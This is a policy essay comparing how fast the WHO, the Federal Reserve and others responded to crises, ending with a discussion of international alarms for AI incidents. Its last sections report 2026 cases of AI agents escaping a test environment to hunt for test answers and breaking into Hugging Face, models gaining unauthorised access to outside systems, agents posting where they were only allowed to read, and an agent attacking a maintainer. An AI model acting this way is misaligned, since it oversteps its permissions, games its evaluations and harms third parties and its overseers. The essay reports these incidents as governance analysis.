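| 5 | The WHO sends governments technical advice that allows for human-to-human transmission |
| 11 | The Wuhan health commission reports no evidence of it, and an expert sent from Beijing calls the outbreak "controlled" |
| 14 | The WHO tweets that Chinese authorities have found no clear evidence of it, but tells a press briefing the same day that it is likely |
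| 19 | The WHO's regional office tweets that there is evidence of limited transmission |
| 20 | Chinese experts confirm it on national television |
| 21 | The WHO calls at least some transmission "now very clear" |

The Chinese statements of 11 January appear in *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, and Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) quotes the WHO's message of 21 January.

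Critics have concentrated on the tweet of 14 January. Tedros defended it that April, saying that the WHO passes on countries' reports "as is" and that its own experts had given a more worrying assessment earlier the same day (UN News, *World health experts will meet Thursday to assess COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020). That is a fair answer to the charge of a cover-up, but a health ministry that saw only the tweet could easily have taken it as the WHO's own view. The WHO could have included its experts' assessment in the same message.

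In early January the WHO had little direct evidence of transmission between people, and it followed its usual practice of basing advice on the balance of existing evidence. The Panel argues that it should have told countries to assume transmission until someone showed otherwise, because new respiratory viruses often spread that way. For a hospital, that would have meant using masks and isolation rooms for a few weeks, a small burden if the assumption turned out to be wrong. The WHO was already recommending such precautions for health workers, so it had less reason to withhold the same assumption from governments.

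### A divided committee

The Emergency Committee first met on 22 January, by teleconference, for four and a half hours. The Panel's *Second report on progress* (2021) found no clear reason why the committee had not met earlier. The committee's 15 members came from 13 countries, including China, the United States, Japan and Thailand. They disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC, and advised that day that it was not.

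Wuhan then announced that it was shutting down its public transport, and Tedros recalled the committee the next day to hear from China. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports that China had 557 confirmed cases, a quarter of them severe, and 17 deaths. The virus had already passed along chains of several people in Wuhan and had begun to spread from person to person outside the city. A preliminary estimate suggested that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and an outbreak grows as long as that number stays above one.

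Japan, South Korea and Thailand also reported cases, and Singapore had a possible one. Even so, several committee members thought it was too early to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), "given its restrictive and binary nature". The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert and offered to meet again in about ten days.

Youngmee Jee, a Korean infectious disease specialist on the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that a declaration requires consensus among the members, and that they did not reach one. But the committee only advises, so Tedros could have declared an emergency on 23 January despite the committee's split. That would have been politically harder, because he would have had to overrule some of his own experts, perhaps against China's wishes, while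 he still needed China's data.

Tedros flew to Beijing with senior staff and met President Xi Jinping. They agreed that an international team of scientists would visit China. The committee met again on 30 January, and this time its members agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC. By then the virus had reached five of the WHO's six regions and had spread between people outside China. Tedros declared the PHEIC that evening.

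The Panel puts the number of cases outside China that day at 98. The WHO reported 83 in its statement, probably using an earlier count. China had 7,711 cases, almost 14 times as many as a week earlier. Part of that increase came from more testing, but governments could see how fast reported cases were rising.

### February and the word "pandemic"

The committee believed on 30 January that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. The WHO published a response plan within days. On 4 February, Tedros told its Executive Board that China had 20,471 confirmed cases and 24 other countries had 176 between them. A joint mission to China from 16 to 24 February reported that China's measures were rapidly reducing transmission, so governments had evidence both that the disease was dangerous and that it could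 be controlled.

By the end of February, 53 countries had confirmed cases, and a week later 93 had. Journalists and others kept asking why the WHO would not call the outbreak a pandemic. The WHO had already declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), its highest alert, but, as Clift notes, hardly anyone outside public health knew what that was.

The WHO also had a reason to avoid the word "pandemic". With influenza, it traditionally meant giving up on containment and focusing on treating the sick. Ryan said on 9 March that "if this was influenza, we would have called a pandemic ages ago", but he worried that governments would stop testing and tracing if they thought the virus was beyond control. When Tedros used the term two days later, he insisted that every country could still change the course of the outbreak.

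The WHO's 11 March statement that COVID-19 was a pandemic created no legal duties for governments and gave Tedros no new powers. The United Kingdom nevertheless launched a new strategy on 12 March, and Donald Trump, who mentioned the WHO's announcement in passing, declared a national emergency on 13 March. If the word "pandemic" did prompt some of the lockdowns that followed, the emergency declaration of 30 January had failed partly because it was poorly communicated, and the WHO could have spoken more plainly in February without a formal declaration.

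### Was the WHO too slow?

The Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the committee's first meeting on 22 January, eight days before the declaration. It also judged that the period from the first reports to the declaration "was too long", according to Global Issues' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* (2021). It blamed the IHR more than individuals. The regulations' verification steps, confidentiality rules and fixed criteria all take time, while news of the outbreak was spreading around the world within hours. The Panel also found that China's national and local authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January.

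The IHR Review Committee, a separate group of experts, reported to the World Health Assembly around the same time. WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021) focuses more on whether countries had followed the rules. It found that their failure to meet some obligations, particularly on preparedness, had helped turn COVID-19 into a protracted emergency. It also proposed a new kind of public notice for events that need urgent action but may not qualify as a PHEIC, which would have suited the situation on 23 January well.

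People who think the delay was serious can cite two studies on the effects of acting late. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that if Italy had locked down a week earlier, it would have had 60% fewer cases and 44% fewer confirmed deaths by 3 May. *The COVID-19 outbreak in Sichuan, China* models what would have happened if the province had declared an emergency later. A one-week delay would have added about 236 symptomatic cases, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. A four-week delay would have added about 9,200. The number of added cases grows much faster than the length of the delay because each infected person can infect others.

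But both studies measure delays in imposing restrictions, and a PHEIC imposes none. An earlier declaration would have saved lives only if it had led governments to act earlier. Clark doubted that it would have. *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe* quotes her as saying that, given how little countries did after 30 January, "we might still have ended up in the same place". Governments could also have dismissed an alarm on 22 January more easily, because only a handful of cases had been confirmed outside China. *Popper’s Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction* nevertheless argues that the WHO's hesitation probably contributed "to some degree" to the weak response, which is plausible but hard to measure.

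The Panel called February "a lost month". According to the Panel, most governments did not fully understand the threat, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Governments also had poor information about their own countries. Most tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so they found mainly imported cases and missed local spread. The resulting low counts looked reassuring. This excuses some of the delay in early February, but less of it later in the month, when several countries were finding cases with no link to China.

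### Governments that moved early

A few governments did not wait for the WHO's alarm. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January that they would screen arriving travellers. On 16 January, Vietnam's deputy prime minister ordered the health ministry to draw up an urgent action plan, and the country set up a single chain of command from the national government down to the villages. The Panel's companion narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives dates for several others:

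| Country | First confirmed case | Early or major step |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 13 January | Emergency operations centre active by 4 January |
| Singapore | 23 January | Task force of several ministries set up on 22 January |
| United States | 21 January | National emergency declared on 13 March |
| Italy | 31 January | National lockdown from 9 March |
| Brazil | 26 February | Closures and flight restrictions from about 12 March |
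| New Zealand | 28 February | National lockdown from 25 March |

A task force is a much smaller step than a lockdown, so the entries in the table are not equivalent. Italy and the United States also restricted travel from China around the start of February. Still, the table shows that Thailand and Singapore had organised a response before they had a patient. The United States declared its emergency 52 days after its first positive test, by which time cases there had been doubling in less than three days.

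The governments that moved early acted on the same press reports and WHO alerts that every other government could read. Most had been through SARS or MERS, which had left them with tested command structures and officials who took a new coronavirus seriously. Official measures of preparedness were a worse guide to which governments would act early. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries on their readiness for epidemics, but it did not move early.

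The Panel compared 28 countries and found that those which recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively did much better. It chose countries with the best, worst and middling results by deaths per head, so the comparison can suggest what successful governments had in common but cannot show how many deaths early action prevented. Early action was not always enough. Many Latin American governments imposed strict measures relatively soon but could not or would not maintain them, and cases climbed. New Zealand, by contrast, contained the virus despite locking down almost four weeks after its first case.

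Still, the contrast is strong evidence against the claim that the WHO's slowness was the main problem. If a government could act well on the information from the first three weeks of January, others could have acted on the much stronger information of 30 January. On the Panel's dating, the WHO lost eight days between the committee's first meeting and the declaration. Many governments then lost five or six weeks. China's secrecy also caused delays early on, when the outbreak was smallest, though nobody knows how the WHO or other governments would have used the missing data.

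In April 2020, Tedros said that the WHO had "sounded the alarm early, and we sounded it often". The claim that it warned often is easier to defend than the claim that it warned early. But the WHO and its regional offices issued 330 technical guidance documents between January and mid-November 2020, other health bodies published more than 570, and the Panel worried that this volume made it hard for countries to tell what mattered most. The advice in late January was also mixed. Governments heard that the outbreak was an international emergency, that China was handling it impressively, and that they should not restrict travel or trade.

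### Closing the borders

Almost all governments disregarded the last of these recommendations. By 23 March 2020, 174 countries, territories and areas had coronavirus-related travel restrictions, including partial and complete closures, according to International Organization for Migration figures cited in *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. The restrictions affected at least 7.3 billion people, or 93% of the world's population.

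Scholars disagree about whether these governments broke the IHR. A government may go further than the WHO recommends, but under Article 43 its measures must have scientific grounds and must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well.

Those who see violations argue that many governments closed their borders indiscriminately, even though testing, tracing and quarantine could have protected their people. The rule exists because banning travel from countries that report outbreaks gives other governments a motive not to report theirs. Some scholars, however, consider the closures a necessary part of preventing infection. Screening travellers for fever misses those who have no symptoms yet, and in early 2020 few countries could test everyone who arrived.

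The answer is probably not the same for all 174. A ban on visitors from one country made little sense once the virus was circulating widely on both sides of the border. A small island with no known cases had a much better argument for closing, because it could still keep the virus out and its hospitals could not have coped with a large outbreak. The WHO based its advice of 30 January on what was known then, so the advice was a weak guide to what was reasonable in late March. No tribunal is likely to settle the question, because the IHR provide for arbitration only where the states involved accept it.

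## Why the Federal Reserve acted faster than the WHO

The time between the start of a crisis and an effective response has five parts: detection, reporting, decision, delivery and action by others. Detection lasts until somebody recognises the problem, and reporting lasts until the news reaches whoever can decide what to do. Decision lasts until they choose a response, and delivery lasts until what they promised, such as dollars, advice or medical supplies, arrives. Action by others lasts until the recipients have done what the response needs from them.

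Public health officials already break delays down in a similar way. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the responsible authorities within one and complete its early response within another seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. For measles, polio and yellow fever, detection took a median of 16 days and the early response 31, but officials typically notified the authorities the same day. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* reports longer delays, with a median of 29 days to detection and another 55 before vaccination started.

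Reporting is probably quick in such studies because health officials are mostly reporting to others in the same country. A government has more to lose when it reports an outbreak to the rest of the world.

| | Fed, 2007 | Fed, 2008 | Fed, 2020 | WHO, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Within a day | Same day | Within days | Several weeks |
| Reporting | None needed | None needed | None needed | 4 days to China's first briefing, weeks for patient data |
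| Decision | 125 days (9 August to 12 December) | 28 days from Lehman's failure to unlimited lines | About two weeks from the first strains | 30 days from the first signal to the PHEIC |
| Delivery | 8 days | 2 days | 4 days | Same day, but only advice |
| Action by others | Banks borrowed at the first auctions | Banks borrowed at once | Days for banks, weeks for insurers | Many governments had done little 41 days later, when Tedros said "pandemic" |

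The Fed decided much sooner than the WHO only in March 2020. In 2007 it took more than four times as long as the WHO did in 2020, and after Lehman's failure it took 28 days, almost the same as the WHO's 30. Its consistent advantage came after the decision, because it could send dollars within days to banks that wanted them.

All these figures depend on the start date. Dollar funding had been tight for over a year when Lehman failed, and the Fed took 14 months to remove the limits on its swap lines if the count starts in August 2007. The WHO's 30 days become about eight weeks if the count starts with the first patients in early December. The parts of the delay also overlap, since the WHO was still waiting for Chinese data while it was deciding.

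### How many people had to agree

Fewer people had to agree at the WHO than at the Fed. Tedros can declare an emergency alone once he has taken advice, while a swap line needs a majority of the Federal Open Market Committee and the consent of a foreign central bank. The committee's vote does not have to be unanimous. Federal Reserve minutes show that William Poole of the St. Louis Fed voted against the Swiss line in December 2007 because he thought the Swiss already held plenty of dollars, but the line still opened.

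The European Central Bank (ECB) was a bigger obstacle in 2007. According to the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007* (2007), Bernanke explained that the Fed had believed for some time that a swap line would help. The ECB, however, would accept one only as part of a broader operation in which the Fed also started auctioning loans to banks in the United States.

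That condition tied the fairly uncontroversial swap line to the contentious auctions. Charles Plosser said he had "no problem" with the swap line but doubted that the Fed should start the auctions then. Jeffrey Lacker opposed the auctions, which he thought would subsidise the riskiest banks. He had said in September that he was more comfortable with a swap line.

Bernanke's account leaves out some of the Fed's hesitation. By 18 September, 40 days after the trouble began, the staff had designed swap lines of up to $40 billion for the ECB and $20 billion for the Swiss. The transcript of that day's meeting (Federal Reserve, 2007) shows that Bernanke held off on asking for a vote because markets seemed to be improving. The Europeans had made only preliminary requests, and several committee members were relieved to have more time. In December, Kevin Warsh told the committee that such ideas had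 been around for months and that this was "not a rapid response".

The committee removed much of this obstacle the day after Lehman failed. It voted unanimously to let its small foreign currency subcommittee enlarge swap lines and open new ones until the end of January 2009, according to the Federal Reserve. Two days later, three more central banks had swap lines.

The number of people who must agree explains some of the Fed's delay in 2007, but not why the WHO took 30 days when its Director-General could decide alone. The number matters more after the decision, because two central banks can carry out a swap between themselves, whereas nearly 200 governments each had to decide how to respond to the WHO's emergency declaration.

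### Information that nobody could withhold

The Fed could see the dollar shortage in market prices without any European government's permission. A Federal Reserve (2007) transcript shows that committee members were already discussing the trouble on a call on 10 August 2007. By December, Bill Dudley could show them that the premium on one-month and three-month loans between banks had risen above its September peak. Some dealers had stopped quoting prices for currency swaps.

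The WHO had to wait for China to share the virus's genome and data on patients, which probably delayed it a lot early on. But if the outbreak already met the criteria on 22 January, as the Independent Panel thought likely, missing information can explain at most the first 22 of the 30 days.

Good information did not make the Fed act quickly in 2007 either. A price can show that dollars have become expensive without showing why. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed thought the main problem was banks' losses and lack of capital, which short-term loans do not fix, while Bernanke thought a shortage of cash was making things worse. Chatham House argues that the response to the financial crisis was fast partly because policymakers understood how financial trouble spreads. That explanation fits the autumn of 2008 better than the first months of the crisis. In December 2007, Richard Fisher reported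 that members of one of the Fed's credit risk groups had struggled to say what the overnight index swap rate was, although the staff wanted to base the minimum bid on it.

The Fed also had gaps in its knowledge in 2020. Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in GlobalCapital's *Economist Brad Setser on swap lines* that Fed officials were probably a bit surprised by how many dollars Japan needed.

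Even a government willing to report an outbreak often doesn't know that one has begun. *The geography of waiting* describes how Ebola spread in Uganda for about six weeks in 2022 before anyone confirmed a case. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics, which had weak links to the national surveillance system. In West Africa, the first known patient of the 2014 epidemic died on 28 December 2013, and the WHO did not hear of the outbreak until 23 March 2014. In May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency two days after the laboratory result and thanked both governments for their frankness, but the virus had already been spreading unnoticed for weeks.

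### Who had the resource

The best explanation for why the Fed delivered faster is that it could create the dollars that banks were short of. The WHO could publish advice on the day of the declaration, but governments controlled the laboratories, hospitals and border posts needed to act on it.

An individual can also hold the means to stop a crisis, as a cyberattack in 2017 showed. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House reports that by that evening an independent researcher had stopped its spread by buying a domain name. The researcher had no authority over the victims, and no international body had jurisdiction over the attack.

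But the Fed could also create dollars in August 2007, so that ability cannot explain why it took 125 days to decide to open swap lines that year and about two weeks in 2020. Comparing the Fed's two decisions is more useful than any comparison between the Fed and the WHO, because the institution, its resource and its authority to open swap lines were the same both times.

By 2020, the Fed had permanent contracts with five central banks and staff who had done this work before. Setser points out that the Fed took a year and a half to develop its tools in the earlier crisis, but had them in use within two or three weeks in 2020. He compares this to the head start that experience with SARS may have given South Korea and Taiwan against COVID-19.

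The crises also differed in cause and speed. In 2007, members worried about rescuing banks from their own bad decisions. In 2020, the shock obviously came from outside the financial system, so in Setser's view there was little reason to punish anyone with expensive loans. The 2020 shock was also much more sudden, so waiting to see whether markets improved would have been harder to defend.

### What the helpers stood to gain

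The United States had its own reasons to lend. Setser says the Fed's help for borrowers who finance American companies was "in no way altruistic". If Japanese insurers had lost access to dollars in 2020, for example, the American companies whose bonds they bought could have found it harder to borrow. Robert Dohner, a former chief international economist at the US Treasury, writes in OMFIF's *The indispensable central bank* that swap lines also support demand for US exports and reduce upward pressure on the dollar.

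The Fed had much the same motive in 2007, when its staff presented the swap line as a way to protect New York markets at almost no risk. Self-interest therefore helps explain why the Fed lent and partly explains whom it lent to, but it doesn't explain how long the Fed took to start.

Self-interest often slows governments' response to an outbreak. The country with the first cases expects travel bans if it reports them. Governments farther away know that closing businesses will be costly but not whether the disease will reach them. In May 2003, while SARS was still spreading, the WHO warned that concealing an outbreak would harm a country more in the end, through lost credibility and a larger epidemic. Even if that is true, the official who decides whether to report has to deal with the consequences of reporting first.

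### How far success depended on others

Swap lines also depend on the ECB holding auctions and on banks bidding in them. In 2007, the Fed could not assume that banks would bid. Many American banks avoided its discount window, the standing facility through which it lends to them, because they feared that borrowing there would make them look desperate. Donald Kohn told the committee that it was hard to lend freely "if no one wants to borrow in a crisis".

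The Fed designed its new auctions to avoid this stigma. A bank typically bid on a Monday and received the money on Thursday, so bidding did not suggest that it needed cash that day. At least ten banks had to share each auction's full amount, which made it harder to single one out. The ECB held its own dollar auctions alongside the Fed's and drew on its swap line twice before the end of the year, according to the New York Fed.

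The Fed could make borrowing attractive with a few rules because the banks wanted dollars anyway. Responding to a health alarm is much harder because governments have to spend money and restrict their citizens, and millions of people have to change what they do every day. This is the most plausible reason so little happened in the weeks after 30 January 2020. It does not explain the 30 days before that, when Tedros only had to decide whether to issue a warning.

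### SARS in 2003

The WHO had fewer formal powers when SARS appeared than it had in 2020. Its regulations required countries to report only a few diseases, according to UN News' *UN health agency gains added powers to confront deadly new diseases*, and the PHEIC did not yet exist. The WHO still issued a global alert, although Fidler (2003), in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, found nothing in those regulations or the WHO's constitution that expressly allowed it to do so.

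WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) records that on 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, reported several cases of an unusual pneumonia at a local hospital. The global alert followed on 12 March. At 2 a.m. Geneva time on 15 March, Singapore told the WHO that a doctor who had treated such patients had fallen ill and was flying home from New York. The WHO identified his flight, and he and two relatives left the plane at a stopover in Frankfurt and went straight into isolation. They did not spread the disease in Germany. Later that morning, the WHO issued an emergency travel advisory. In April it went further and told people to postpone non-essential trips to places including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto.

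Governments mostly accepted this. Canada protested about the advice on Toronto but did not dispute the WHO's right to give it. In May 2003, the WHO reported that all countries that imported cases after the March advisory had prevented further spread or kept it very low, except for provinces in China. But the WHO was judging its own work before the outbreak was over, and the same document describes a fast-growing outbreak in Taiwan. SARS was also easier to contain than COVID-19, because people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms.

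The WHO issued its alert 29 days after it received China's first official report, of 305 cases and five deaths, on 11 February. The declaration in 2020 took almost the same time. The WHO looks faster if the delay is measured from Urbani's report, which came 12 days before the alert. China did not let a WHO team into Guangdong, the province where the disease began, until 2 April, but the WHO could act before then because it had information from Vietnam, Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada.

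In May 2003, the World Health Assembly backed the WHO's use of such alerts in a non-binding resolution. WHO staff had proposed wording that would have let the organization investigate an outbreak after only informing the government concerned. But the final text required it to work with national authorities, so a country could still keep inspectors out.

### Does institutional design matter less than possession of the means?

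Formal powers and voting rules explain little of the variation in these cases. The WHO lacked clear authority to issue its SARS alert, yet it did so about as quickly as it declared an emergency in 2020, when its authority was explicit. A better Emergency Committee might have saved eight days in January 2020, but it could not have tested patients. Once an institution had made a decision, having the means to carry it out mattered more than formal powers or voting rules.

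The Fed already had the means to act, but design also made a large difference. Because it had permanent contracts with its main partners, it did not have to negotiate new ones with them in March 2020. An institution that controls a vital resource but has not agreed in advance how to share it may be as slow as the Fed was in 2007.

A handful of cases cannot establish causes, because there are too many possible explanations to test against so few crises. Earlier crises also affected the responses to later ones. The Fed reused its 2008 tools in 2020, and governments revised the WHO's regulations after SARS. All of these cases are famous, and less dramatic emergencies might show a different pattern.

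### Is the comparison unfair?

A defender of the WHO could fairly object that lending money is easier than stopping a virus. The Fed can end a dollar shortage by creating enough dollars to meet banks' needs. But even a government that did everything right in early 2020 had to keep finding and isolating patients for months.

The Fed could not quickly solve the harder part of the financial crisis, which was banks' losses. Brian Madigan, one of its senior economists, warned the committee in December 2007 that auctions and swap lines would not address these losses, and banks, governments and central banks spent years dealing with them. Setser doubts that the swap lines would have worked in 2020 if the Fed had not bought enormous amounts of Treasuries at the same time.

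The objection rules out ranking the two institutions by how long they took to end their crises. It has less force against comparing how quickly they made decisions, since issuing a warning is no harder in practical terms than approving a loan. By that measure, the Fed was much slower than the WHO in 2007, about as fast in 2008 and faster in 2020. The objection also doesn't undermine the difference in information. Dollar shortages show up in prices that anyone can read, while the WHO often learns about an outbreak from a government that has reasons not to report it.

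The WHO can also work quickly when its partners are willing and able to finish the task. In March 2003, it connected 11 laboratories through a shared website and daily conference calls, and within about a month they had identified the coronavirus that caused SARS. The laboratories had the samples, equipment and scientists they needed, and their success didn't depend on governments closing schools or borders.

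## Who would raise the alarm across borders in an AI emergency

Nobody can declare an international AI emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body coordinates responses to AI incidents and that countries have no common protocol for reporting them. As of late 2026, there are only a few duties to inform a regulator and some forums where governments can choose to talk.

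### Who has to tell whom

| Channel | Who tells whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models tell the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models tell the state's emergency services office | Within 15 days |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nobody has a duty to report | No deadline |
| UN technology office | Nobody has a duty to report | No deadline |
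| Cybercrime contact points | Police ask foreign police for help | Offices answer at all hours |

The EU comes closest to having a cross-border alarm, because one office receives reports for 27 countries. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to that office, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. Developers must report without "undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

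Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity, starting with requests for information. Shortly before the powers took effect, The Next Web put the unit's staff at 36.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires the regulator to warn a foreign government. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model. It would also require reports of a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, but only if they happen outside structured testing. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's two sponsors cited a July 2026 breach as an example of the danger when they introduced the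 bill. That breach happened during a test, so the bill would not have required a report.

Several governments have AI safety or security institutes, which evaluate advanced models and run joint tests through an international network. Chatham House wants governments to give these institutes formal roles in crisis response, beyond their present research and advice. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House says the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could begin writing protocols for cross-border incidents.

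The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a working network of contact points. Each member country keeps one open day and night so that foreign police can ask for help with evidence. The network would be useful after an attack that used AI, but it serves criminal investigations, and nobody has to use it to warn others that a model has behaved dangerously.

Chatham House recommended in March 2026 that the United States and China set up emergency back-channels on AI, modelled on the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Scientists from both countries have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on some risks they consider unacceptable. The meetings help them understand each other, but a scientist who hears about an incident can't commit a government to reveal it.

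### Eight criteria for an international response

If a government did want to warn others, it would need some way of deciding which incidents deserve it. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, propose a flowchart. They began with 27 possible criteria, taken from the rules for health, nuclear safety, finance, cybersecurity and AI, and reduced them to eight. An assessor takes them in order:

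1. **AI's role.** Was an AI system a cause? If not, discard the incident.
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military uses? If so, discard it.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. **Pattern.** Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
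5. **Harm.** Does the harm fit a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic, the top two of five levels?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversible harm.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share?

The assessor reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Severe harm leads to escalation only if it also spreads across borders, and a near miss leads to an alert.

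The framework applies whether or not somebody caused the incident on purpose, which investigators rarely know in the first hours. The IHR likewise apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. It worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. Two Russian influence operations also led to escalation. In one, a network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI companies to collect as training data.

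An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, led to an alert. Researchers had got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, but the harm up to that point was modest.

The discarded cases are more debatable. The flowchart excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities stopped, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It also excluded OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI could have helped detect that danger but did not cause it. It is reasonable to limit an AI alarm to dangers that AI causes, but another system then has to catch such cases.

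The pattern criterion mattered most for harms that accumulate. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people without their consent. Each image alone fell below the threshold, so the assessors escalated the case only when they counted the images together. But the paper reports that neither this case nor the psychological harm from chatbots reached the "severe" level in any single category of its numerical scale. In both cases, the decision to escalate seems to have depended partly on the assessors' own judgement of severity.

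A wider weakness of the test is that the same people designed the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The exercise is useful for finding unclear rules, but it cannot show how often officials under pressure would reach the right answer.

### What the test found missing

Better triggers would still need defined terms and somebody who has the data. One trigger in the AI Act, for instance, is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a developer would have to list all those obligations, decide what breaks each one and find signs of a breach in its records. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for such terms.

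The EU's rules for computer failures in finance already use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses, and they require firms to add up related incidents. For harms with no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues would copy how banks monitor fraud, where a bank expects some losses and escalates when they rise above a set level. AI companies would first need common categories, since OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different kinds of psychological harm.

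Information about one danger may also be spread among several organisations. A developer can see that its model gave someone dangerous help but not what the person did next. Victims see the damage but may not know that AI caused it. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence operations, which no developer's records revealed.

### The Hugging Face breach, criterion by criterion

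In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for the test's answers. The case is not among the ten in the paper, and it shows how important the wording of the criteria is.

AI was clearly a cause of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed all of it to an autonomous AI agent system, before the company knew whose system it was.

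It is less clear whether these incidents fall within the framework's scope. The framework adopts the exclusions in existing law and adds none of its own, and the AI Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. An assessor who thought the research exemption applied would discard the case at this point.

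The next step depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI could still switch the agents off, and it stopped the tests soon after an alert on 19 July. But by then the agents had been acting outside the test environment for more than a week. A developer can't use an off switch while it is unaware of the problem, so immediate escalation seems the better reading. The paper offers little guidance. In another case it classed as loss of control, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and the paper assigned that case only an alert.

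If the assessor decided that OpenAI had kept control, the case would continue through the flowchart. It would count as part of a pattern, because OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorised internet access in May. The known harm was limited to some internal data, code and credentials, and there was no sign that anyone had tampered with the models that Hugging Face hosts for the public. The two companies contained the breach themselves. The case would still qualify as a near miss because other developers run similar tests, and the flowchart would lead to an alert.

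The same facts can therefore lead to all three results, depending on two definitions that governments have not agreed on.

### How long the news took in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

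A third case became public in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German website they were only permitted to read.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When it told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
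| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents and the German website | May | Not public | Not public | 4 September |

Most of the delay in the first two cases came before the developer understood what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted the three organisations within three days. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

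OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw signs of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, but the company resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. It accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The warnings resemble the unexplained deaths in Ituri before the laboratory identified Ebola, except that OpenAI already had most of the evidence on its own computers.

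Anthropic's delay is harder to excuse on technical grounds. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found all three incidents in 141,006 test runs. A similar review in the spring could probably have found the earliest incidents months sooner. OpenAI's announcement was the most effective alarm of the summer, although no rule gave it that role.

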